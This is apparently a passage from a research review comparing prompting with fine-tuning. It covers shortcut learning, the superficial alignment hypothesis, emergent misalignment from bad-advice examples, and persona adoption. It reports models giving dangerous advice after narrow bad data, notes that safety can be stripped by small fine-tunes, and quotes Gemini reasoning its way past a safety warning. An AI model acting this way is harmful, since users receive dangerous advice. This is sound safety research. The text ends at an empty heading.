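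| Worked solutions | In the prompt | In training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 56.7% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 66.3% |
| Wrong content | 39.5% (invalid steps) | 63.1% (wrong final answers) |
| Steps out of order | 23.1% | 56.1% |
| Material from other problems | 11.0% | 44.5% |

Worked solutions with wrong content kept 73% of the improvement when used in the prompt and 67% when used for training. Putting the steps out of order removed most or all of it, and adding material from other problems left the model worse than having no worked solutions. The effect had the same direction in both settings, and the proportions are surprisingly close given that the models, tests and types of damage were all different. When the prompted model got a problem right, its own steps were nearly always valid, so it had not copied the faulty reasoning. The models trained on shuffled steps did copy the disorder.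 More than 92% of their replies opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was any reasoning to reconsider.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters in training and content hardly does. However, their experiment with corrupted numbers shows that random errors in the content are tolerable only while the training data still favour the correct digits. Replacing 70% of the digits in the training solutions with random ones lowered the average only to 62.0%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 2.7%. The training loss can explain this sharp drop. At 70%, a digit is correct with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each of the nine wrong digits has a probability of 0.07. The correct digit remains the most likely, so a model that favours likely tokens can still calculate. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the training teaches the model to write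 random digits.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since removing 20% of words such as "wait" and "but" from the data gave a lower average than removing all of them.

Developers often filter training data by keeping only solutions whose final answer is correct. Li and colleagues' shuffled data would pass this check because they left the final solution intact, even though the shuffling removed all the benefit of training. The check would also discard the solutions with wrong answers, which were nearly as useful as correct ones.

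In prompts, content that doesn't suit the question can also do harm when the model copies it. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose prompt contained a solved problem about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The paper reports that the model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to 18, which did not fit the new problem. The solved example was correct, but its wording was too similar to the question's.

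### Length and word position

A model can also learn a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave models two-label tasks in which all examples of one label were unusually short and all examples of the other were unusually long. They put sixteen such demonstrations in the prompts of five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the same models with LoRA on 200 examples chosen the same way. In both regimes, accuracy fell on test inputs whose length did not match their label. The effect generally began at around eight demonstrations and grew with more. On one dataset, a difference of about three tokens between the labels' average lengths was enough to cause the effect. Larger models were not consistently more or less biased.

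The finding transfers in direction, but the effect sizes can't be compared because the amounts of data differ. Schoch and Ji also combined the two regimes. They took a Llama 3 model that had learned from fine-tuning to associate one label with short inputs, and put sixteen demonstrations of the opposite pattern in its prompt, which countered the bias. A prompt can therefore repair a shallow effect of training. But an evaluator who always tests a fine-tuned model with a few balanced demonstrations may miss a bias that users will encounter when they prompt the model without them.

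Word position is a similar shortcut. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, asked models to turn statements into questions. The eight demonstrations fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a shortcut, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the correct question starts with "Haven't", but the shortcut produces one that starts with "Have". Most models did well on new sentences where the rules agreed, but their performance varied widely where the rules conflicted.

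Models that had seen more code in pre-training tended to choose the grammatical rule, and model size explained less of the variation. Earlier fine-tuning studies, which Mueller and colleagues set out to extend, had also found that a model's preference for grammatical rules depends on its pre-training. When the examples fit more than one rule, pre-training helps determine which one the model adopts, in both in-context learning and fine-tuning. Worked solutions often improved scores on familiar kinds of sentence but not on out-of-distribution ones.

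In alignment experiments, the unwanted feature can be the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice, using LoRA and 6,000 pairs of answers to the same questions. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, fifty times each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. The risky advice made some replies broadly harmful. Only forty safe examples then seemed to correct the model, and another phase of risky advice no longer affected it.

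The researchers later noticed that the safe answers behind this seemingly easy and lasting fix were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and another round of risky advice made the model harmful again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier studies suggested. But their evidence mainly undermines the apparent fix, because risky advice still produced harmful replies after they matched the lengths. They tested only one model, mostly on one subject, but any experiment that replaces bad demonstrations with good ones, in a prompt or in training, could mislead in the same way if it does not match their lengths.

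### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a few examples mostly teach form, perhaps the training that turns a base model into an assistant does too. This idea comes from LIMA, a 2023 study in which Zhou and colleagues got a capable assistant by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 examples. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. If the hypothesis is right, a prompt should be able to do much of what post-training does.

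Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence. They let a post-trained model such as Llama-2-chat answer a question q with the tokens o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on. At each position t they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and ranked all possible next tokens by

p_θ(o | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the post-trained model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". The base model would also have produced most of the words that conveyed facts.

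However, counting changed tokens understates the effect of post-training, because the base model predicted each token from the post-trained model's answer up to that point. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", the base model can easily continue the refusal, so nearly every later token counts as unchanged. A change in 5% of tokens can therefore determine whether the user gets help with something dangerous.

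Lin and colleagues' second piece of evidence was a prompt called URIAL. It contains rules about being helpful, honest and harmless, and three questions with answers that each respond politely, list the details and end with a summary. On 1,000 test questions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap on MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, compared with 8.29 and 7.42 for the official post-trained version. For GPT-4, the second-turn scores were 5.04 with URIAL and 9.03 for the post-trained version. They also traced part of URIAL's success to its decoding settings. Removing the demonstrations but keeping those settings lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2's score by less than half a point.

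The official assistants were trained on far more than three examples, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also gave both methods the same high-quality question-and-answer pairs, from three to as many as fit in the prompt, and extended fine-tuning to 4,000 pairs. On the first turn, in-context learning (ICL) and fine-tuning were almost equal in Mistral-7B-v0.2 up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. In Llama-3.1-8B, ICL was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match ICL's best score. Lower-quality data made both methods worse.

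On the second turn, fine-tuning was consistently better, and adding demonstrations to the prompt lowered the score below the base model's own. All the examples were single exchanges, so a second turn was out-of-distribution. The prompted models seem to have copied the single-exchange format along with the style, while the fine-tuned ones did not. Giving URIAL's demonstrations a second turn raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, so the form of the demonstrations caused much of the problem. Even with this explanation, the results support only a weaker version of the hypothesis, that a few demonstrations can produce an assistant's manner with either method. A test limited to one exchange misses an important difference between the methods.

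### How much information alignment adds

Part of the dispute is about the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

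The program may contain a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or the matrices that LoRA adds. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program if it can use a pre-trained model. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, but any working program gives an upper limit on it.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while no base model in the study exceeded 29.6% without adaptation. The best of the shortest programs were mostly prompts, the best medium-length ones trained the model on a small set of examples, and the best of the longest stored LoRA weights. Program length puts in-context learning and fine-tuning on one scale, and these results fit the matched comparisons, in which prompting does well with little data and fine-tuning overtakes it with more.

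Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed much more information, about 5 million bits, to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easy to reach. They note that the post-training data included training examples for the same benchmarks, which may explain part of the effect.

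The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, and the paper uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. A short program shows that an ability was already accessible, but not whether a model will use it to help or harm someone. The hypothesis therefore needs a separate test for safety.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured the two separately. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing only its output layer, the final matrix, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. They froze the rest of the Llama 2 base model, trained this layer to imitate Llama 2 Chat, and compared the result with the URIAL prompt and with LIMA fine-tuning. The figures are for the 7B model. Lower scores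 are safer on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Toxigen, a test of toxic language.

| Model | GSM8K maths | TruthfulQA | AdvBench | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| After LIMA fine-tuning | 5.8% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| With new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

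The prompt and LIMA fine-tuning brought similar, small improvements on maths and truthfulness. On harmful requests, the prompt made the model much safer, while fine-tuning made it less safe. The 13B model showed the same pattern, though its AdvBench score rose only slightly with fine-tuning (0.80 for the base model, 0.05 with the prompt and 0.82 after fine-tuning).

URIAL and LIMA used different data, so comparing them doesn't show that prompting makes models safe and fine-tuning makes them dangerous. URIAL's rules call for harmless answers and its demonstrations include safety disclaimers, while the LIMA examples mainly teach a model to answer what users ask. Base models often fail to give usable answers, whether or not the request is harmful, so training one to be helpful can also make it better at answering harmful requests. A fair test would use the same demonstrations for prompting and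 fine-tuning, and score responses to harmful requests separately. Zhao and colleagues matched the data but did not test safety.

Harmlessness of this kind looks more superficial than helpfulness. The new output layer removed all the measured harm but recovered only about half of the improvement in maths. In one example, it made the 7B model set out a shopping bill in neat steps like the chat model's, but the model still added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, where a refusal usually begins.

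Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to the output layer, and that training this layer gives neither short programs nor high scores. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, which is a lot to train for a supposedly shallow change. The result still shows that the base model's internal state already distinguishes harmful requests well enough for a change to the output layer to produce refusals.

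Alignment that is easy to add may also be easy to remove. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety. They could restore 88% of the lost effect by reattaching the trained output layer.

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of harmlessness. Rao and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment, even though the fine-tuning had made the models' replies to ordinary questions harmful. A prompt or a small training set that restores refusals may therefore fail to reduce harmful advice on everyday matters.

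## Narrow bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment (EM) is a useful test of transfer because researchers have looked for it with both fine-tuning and in-context learning. They first found it in fine-tuned models, failed to find it in a prompted one, and later found it in other prompted models with different examples. The two methods have effects in the same direction in some models but not in others, and the differences help narrow down the cause.

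### The fine-tuning result and the first prompt test

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not have this effect. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter as well as its flaws.

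Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. EM therefore depends heavily on the model, even within fine-tuning.

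Betley and colleagues also put up to 256 insecure-code examples in GPT-4o's context, and Afonin and colleagues report that this produced no emergent misalignment. This is the closest the early work comes to a matched comparison, since the model and the kind of data were the same, and the finding appears not to have transferred. But the fine-tuning set had 6,000 examples, more than twenty times as many as the longest prompt, and the test covered only one model and one kind of example.

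### Sixteen bad answers in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues changed both the model and the examples. They tested eleven models from four families, using three datasets of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports that Turner and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o in 2025. These datasets pair harmless questions with harmful answers. In one example, a user asks about training for a first skydive, and the answer recommends skipping most of the training.

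Each prompt contained sixteen such pairs from a single domain, followed by one open-ended test question. The researchers had 48 test questions and excluded any from the same domain as the pairs, which removed four for finance, seven for medicine and two for sports. Each model answered each remaining question three times. GPT-4o then graded every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the others as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30.

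They also asked the questions with no examples in the prompt. Only one answer, Gemini 3 Pro's advice on keeping a neighbour off a lawn, counted as misaligned, but its suggestions were legal, if unfriendly. The examples therefore caused nearly all the misalignment in the first column below. The second column shows results for prompts with sixteen false answers to trivia questions from TruthfulQA.

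| Model | Misaligned after bad advice | Misaligned after false trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0% | 4.5% |
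| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trivia result is more surprising, because these answers give no directly harmful advice. One of them claims that you can use a person's true name to curse them. Answers containing conspiracy theories raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 32.6%, while answers containing logical falsehoods, such as denying that all real numbers are real numbers, raised it to only 3.1%.

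These rates are probably slight underestimates. Two of the researchers graded 136 answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on more than 90% of them. Nearly all the disagreements were over misaligned answers that GPT-4o had not marked as misaligned.

### Example count, model size and reasoning

As Afonin and colleagues increased the number of examples with false trivia answers from 2 to 32, the misalignment rate rose, more steeply in Gemini 3 Pro than in Kimi K2 Thinking. Two examples were enough to produce some misaligned answers. After reading that bulls hate red and that people use only a small part of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro advised a user who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

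However, adding more examples does not always increase misbehaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro between 2 and 64 pieces of risky financial advice. The rate of misbehaviour was about 40% with two to eight examples, 27% with sixteen and 8% with 64, as the model refused more often. They used only one set of examples, so the decline may reflect which examples came later in the set rather than how many there were. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer prompt brings a model closer to its fine-tuned version.

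Afonin and colleagues conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible. Of nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model, the larger one had a clearly higher rate in five, a clearly lower rate in one and a similar rate in three. This count overstates the evidence, because three of the five compare Qwen3 Max, at about 1%, with a smaller model at exactly zero, where the confidence interval method gives a zero-width interval. The other two both compare Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. For fine-tuned models, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that susceptibility rises with size, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship across eight models. The safer conclusion for both in-context learning and fine-tuning is that size offers no protection.

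Written reasoning did not lower the rate either. With reasoning turned on, the rate went from 12.8% to 15.9% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.8% to 4.5% in Grok 4.1 Fast, though both differences were within the margin of error.

### The same answers as examples or as documents

Liu and colleagues tested whether bad advice in a prompt affects a model differently when it is presented as an example to imitate. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers in two forms. In one, each answer followed its question, as in the prompts of Afonin and colleagues. In the other, the answers appeared word for word as document excerpts to consult. They repeated this with ten separate sets of answers per domain and 64 test questions.

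The financial answers produced misaligned replies 30.6% of the time when presented as examples and 0.6% of the time when presented as documents. The figures for sports were 32.3% and 0.8%. Removing every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or acute distress barely changed the gap.

In further variations on the financial answers, question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples had no effect. When the prompt contained harmful documents and an instruction to continue their style and attitude, 68.0% of replies were misaligned. Safe documents with the same instruction produced no misaligned replies, so the prompt needs both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

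Afonin and colleagues had not tested prompts that put the bad answers in genuine earlier assistant turns, the format closest to fine-tuning data. This format had almost no effect on a new set of 35 questions, where Gemini gave misaligned replies 4.8% of the time after bad financial advice and 1.0% after bad sports advice. When the exchanges were instead written out as text with an open slot for the assistant's next answer, the rate on the same questions was between 53% and 68%. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the earlier pattern raised the rate for the assistant-turn format to around 50%.

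The effect also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 showed it at a lower rate, and Kimi K2.5 showed it weakly and only with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies, but each answered only 32 times per condition. A model that gives misaligned replies 9% of the time would still give none in 32 answers about one time in twenty.

### Fine-tuned on the same advice

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the three advice datasets that Afonin and colleagues had used in prompts. The misalignment rates were 26.8% after medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. All three are higher than the highest bad-advice rate among the eleven prompted models, but the studies differ in almost everything except the source of the examples.

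| | Afonin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Haseeb and Tahir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | ICL | ICL | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Model | Eleven, up to 1 trillion parameters or more | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Bad answers | 16 | 8 | About 5,400 to 6,400 |
| Test questions | 48, minus those from the same domain | 64 | 168 from other domains |
| Grader | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.8 | A DeepSeek model |
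| Minimum coherence | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Misaligned | 0% to 21.4% | 30.6% and 32.3% | 26.8% to 34.5% |

The choice of questions alone can greatly change the rate. When Haseeb and Tahir tested the same three fine-tuned models on nine other questions, the rates rose to 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on wrong career advice misbehaved far more on some of 44 standard questions than on others, and most often on those about safety and harm. Neither the similarity between the last two columns of the table nor the difference between the outer two is therefore good evidence about the relative size of the effects.

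A comparison within one model family is more informative. Liu and colleagues put eight pieces of risky financial advice in the prompts of four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model gave misaligned answers 2.7% of the time and the others 0%, and the largest stayed at 0% with 128 examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of the models that had scored 0%, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on bad answers about one topic, such as finance. It then often gave harmful answers on other topics too. For Qwen2.5, the fine-tuning result therefore did not transfer to in-context learning, even in direction, at the numbers of examples tested.

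Liu and colleagues note that most of the open models refused or became incoherent instead of following the reckless pattern. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can make a model less likely to refuse, whereas a model that sees the bad advice only in its prompt still has its safety training intact.

### Code, advice and the task of the examples

The early failure with GPT-4o may have had more to do with code than with prompting. Afonin and colleagues put 64 insecure-code examples in the prompts of four Gemini and Qwen models and found no misalignment. With 64 examples of risky financial advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a misalignment rate of 17%. They suggest that code examples are too unlike the open-ended test questions. After the code examples, Qwen3 Max responded to a request for help with a hangover by writing a web application.

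Format also matters in fine-tuning, but less than in prompts, where code examples seem to cause no misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote the same training content in two formats, as advice and as code. For example, bad medical advice about donating blood became a function that returned the wrong waiting period. Training on the code version produced less misalignment than the advice version in every case, by 52.5% on average.

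The relevant difference may be what the user asks the model to do. Askin and colleagues separated the topic of a request from its task by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They generated 4,100 training questions for each of the twelve combinations, fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers to each set, and tested every model on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. It was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, though it also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

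They saw the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task was a rule for choosing the answer, and "misaligned" meant only that the model gave the second of two valid answers, such as the first item in a sequence instead of the last. After ten training steps on one task in one topic, the share of second answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points for that task in all five topics, including an unrelated one. For other tasks, the rise ranged from almost nothing to 78 points.

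This raises a problem for the usual tests of EM in either regime. Removing financial questions after training on financial advice controls for topic, but many of the remaining questions still ask for advice. The measured misbehaviour may therefore span many topics but fairly few kinds of task. Askin and colleagues also found that questions differ in how much room they leave for a coherent but harmful answer, so testing the same model on summarisation requests could make it look safer.

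The task account only partly fits the prompt experiments. It explains why advice examples cause broad misbehaviour and code examples do not. But false trivia answers also led to dangerous advice, and stating a fact is a different task from giving advice. For prompts, it may be enough that the examples and the test questions both call for a short answer in ordinary prose. Askin and colleagues tested the twelve combinations only in training. Running them as prompts would show whether task matters more than topic there too.

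A rate of zero after code examples may also hide a change that other questions would reveal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but substantial misalignment returned on two of them when a system prompt about coding was added. An equivalent test for ICL would put the insecure code in the prompt and phrase the final question as a coding request.

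### One rate, several kinds of misbehaviour

Suppose a prompted and a fine-tuned model both gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. One might lie to its users while the other insulted them. To tell such cases apart, Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those from the training domain. For each behaviour, let r be the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. The score is

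Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both score 0.2.

The team fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets with LoRA and compared these scores with the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. The rate was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, but not to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

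Some changes did not show up in the standard rate. Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the standard questions but an average score of 0.18 for discrimination. Training on wrong mathematics answers also gave an average rate of zero, but an average score of 0.31 for deception. The deception scores need some caution because the original models already behaved deceptively on 46% to 70% of the items, so a modest increase gives a high score. Each result also comes from a single training run.

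In-context learning and fine-tuning could therefore produce equal rates of misbehaviour but different behaviour, and the 0% rate for insecure code in prompts does not rule out a more specific effect. EMERGE has so far covered only fine-tuned models, but its test items could also be put after a prompt full of bad advice.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same models to see which questions drew harmful answers. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from its average activations on the training data. After fine-tuning on insecure code, questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers (the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 across four models). When the prompt instead contained eight openly evil answers, more distant questions tended to draw more harmful answers (average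 correlation +0.43).

They take the difference as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply give the model a general evil persona. But the comparison is unfair to ICL, because the prompts contained evil answers to general questions, while they still measured distance from the insecure code. If a prompted model misbehaved most on questions resembling its own examples, its misbehaviour could easily show no correlation with distance from the code, or a positive one. The experiment does show that open models can become harmful in context when the examples are blatant enough. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harm score was 17 with the prompt and 28 after fine-tuning.

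### A conflict between safety and context

Afonin and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment in a prompted model comes from a conflict between giving safe answers and following patterns in its context, both of which it learned to do in training. As their first evidence, they examined 264 reasoning traces from misaligned answers and found that 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one case, a user with no diving experience planned to try scuba equipment in the ocean. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, then replied that nothing bad would happen. On another attempt at the same question, the model put safety first and listed the ways the user could die.

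They then added one of two short instructions to the start of the prompts with false trivia answers.

| Model | No instruction | "Prioritize Safety" | "Prioritize adhering to context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0.0% | 15.1% |

(The paper gives the Qwen model's rate without an instruction as 3.4% here and 4.5% elsewhere.) The safety instruction lowered the rate in all four models, and the context instruction raised it in every model except Grok 4. Most explanations, including the conflict hypothesis, predict this, since a model trained to follow instructions should become safer when told to be safe. The reasoning traces are better evidence because the conflict appears in them without prompting from the researchers.

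Liu and colleagues found that harmful documents had almost no effect, which suggests that the cause is narrower than following context in general. The conflict seems to arise only when the model treats the bad answers as behaviour to continue. This also offers a simple explanation for the trivia result. A model that merely keeps giving false answers will give harmful advice whenever a false answer is dangerous, as it is for a question about diving alone.

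As it stands, this hypothesis cannot explain EM after fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model answers the test questions with no bad examples in its context. If the hypothesis is right about prompts, bad examples increase broad misbehaviour in some models in both settings, but through different mechanisms.

### An adopted persona

Under the belief-updating theory, a reckless or dishonest persona could explain EM in both in-context learning and fine-tuning. Conspiracy theories had ten times the effect of logical falsehoods on Gemini 3 Pro, which gives this some support, because a model that only continued a pattern of false answers should respond about equally to both. Repeating a conspiracy theory is also stronger evidence of a person's character than repeating a logical falsehood. A description can replace the examples. When Liu and colleagues described a misaligned persona in the prompt,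 Gemini's rate was 68.8% for finance and 42.2% for sports.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on insecure code with LoRA moved its activations by about 8 units along a direction associated with a misaligned persona, while fine-tuning on secure code barely moved them. But different kinds of bad data may not all bring out the same persona. In one Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions produced by medical and financial advice were similar, while those produced by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

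The training method matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code activated the persona direction in models with 32 billion parameters, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. In another experiment, steering a smaller model away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised its misalignment from about 24% to 51%, though each condition was run only once.

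If two ways of training on the same data can work through different mechanisms, we need direct evidence before concluding that training and prompting share one. Haseeb and Tahir's method is one way to look for it. In each of their fine-tuned models, they found the five attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that contributed most to the misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three models. In the finance model, restoring the original output of the five heads cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. The same measurement on a prompted model would show whether bad advice acts through those heads when it is only in the context.

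## Harmless-looking data that changes a model's character

Almost all the bad examples in the experiments on broad misbehaviour had a visible fault, even if it was only a factual error. Other datasets contain only true or meaningless text and still change how a model behaves. Facts about a notorious person's life can change a model's character through both in-context learning and fine-tuning, while similar facts about birds or food do so only through fine-tuning. Number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference pass that preference on to a model fine-tuned on them, but reportedly not to one that sees them in a prompt.

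### Biographical facts in a prompt

Weird generalisation is a broad change in behaviour after a model adapts to narrow, benign data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues described it for fine-tuned models in 2025. For example, a model trained on old names for birds sometimes adopts the persona of someone from a past century (recounted in Nief, Fu and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026).

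Berczi and colleagues tested whether a prompt can have the same effect. Their prompts contained k questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, each true and harmless on its own. One gives the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border. Others cover his favourite music and daily habits, and none expresses a moral or political view. They then asked the model either one of five questions about identity, such as its name or year of birth, or one of five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Each question was asked twenty times in separate conversations. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

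Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after fifteen, following the S-shaped curve that the log-odds formula predicts. The model's alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, and was between 20 and 30 with 32 facts.

These scores depend a good deal on the questions. On a broader set of 38, which also covered daily life, science and the role of AI in society, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. One of the original five asks the model to choose historical figures for a dinner party, and the answer can easily reveal a persona. The broader set is a better guide to what ordinary users would notice.

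GPT-4.1 was more resistant, identifying as Hitler in at most about 90% of answers, and its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the open models. But a model that resists one persona may easily adopt another. In the *Terminator* films, the title character is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With material set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after a single example and levelled off at 70% to 79%, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. With material set in 1995, both models gave evil answers only 2% to 8% of the time.

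Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ninety of the Hitler facts, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on the same model with the same kind of data. The fine-tuned model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two epochs and 99% after five, compared with 90% for the prompted model. For this persona, fine-tuning shifts the model's identity in the same direction as prompting, and by a similar amount if the training is moderate.

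### Role-play and trained personas

The mechanism may still differ between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In a comment on Berczi and colleagues' post, a reader who had tried to repeat the experiment reported that Llama often detected the set-up. After fifteen facts and a question about gender roles, it replied that the user seemed to be compiling a profile of somebody, and requested more context. Berczi and colleagues responded that they had seen the same behaviour and that prompted personas are "largely role-play". They added that early experiments suggest fine-tuned models take on the persona more fully, but gave no figures.

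A harmful answer given in character can do as much damage as any other, but role-play may be easier to stop with an instruction.

### Tags and counter-evidence

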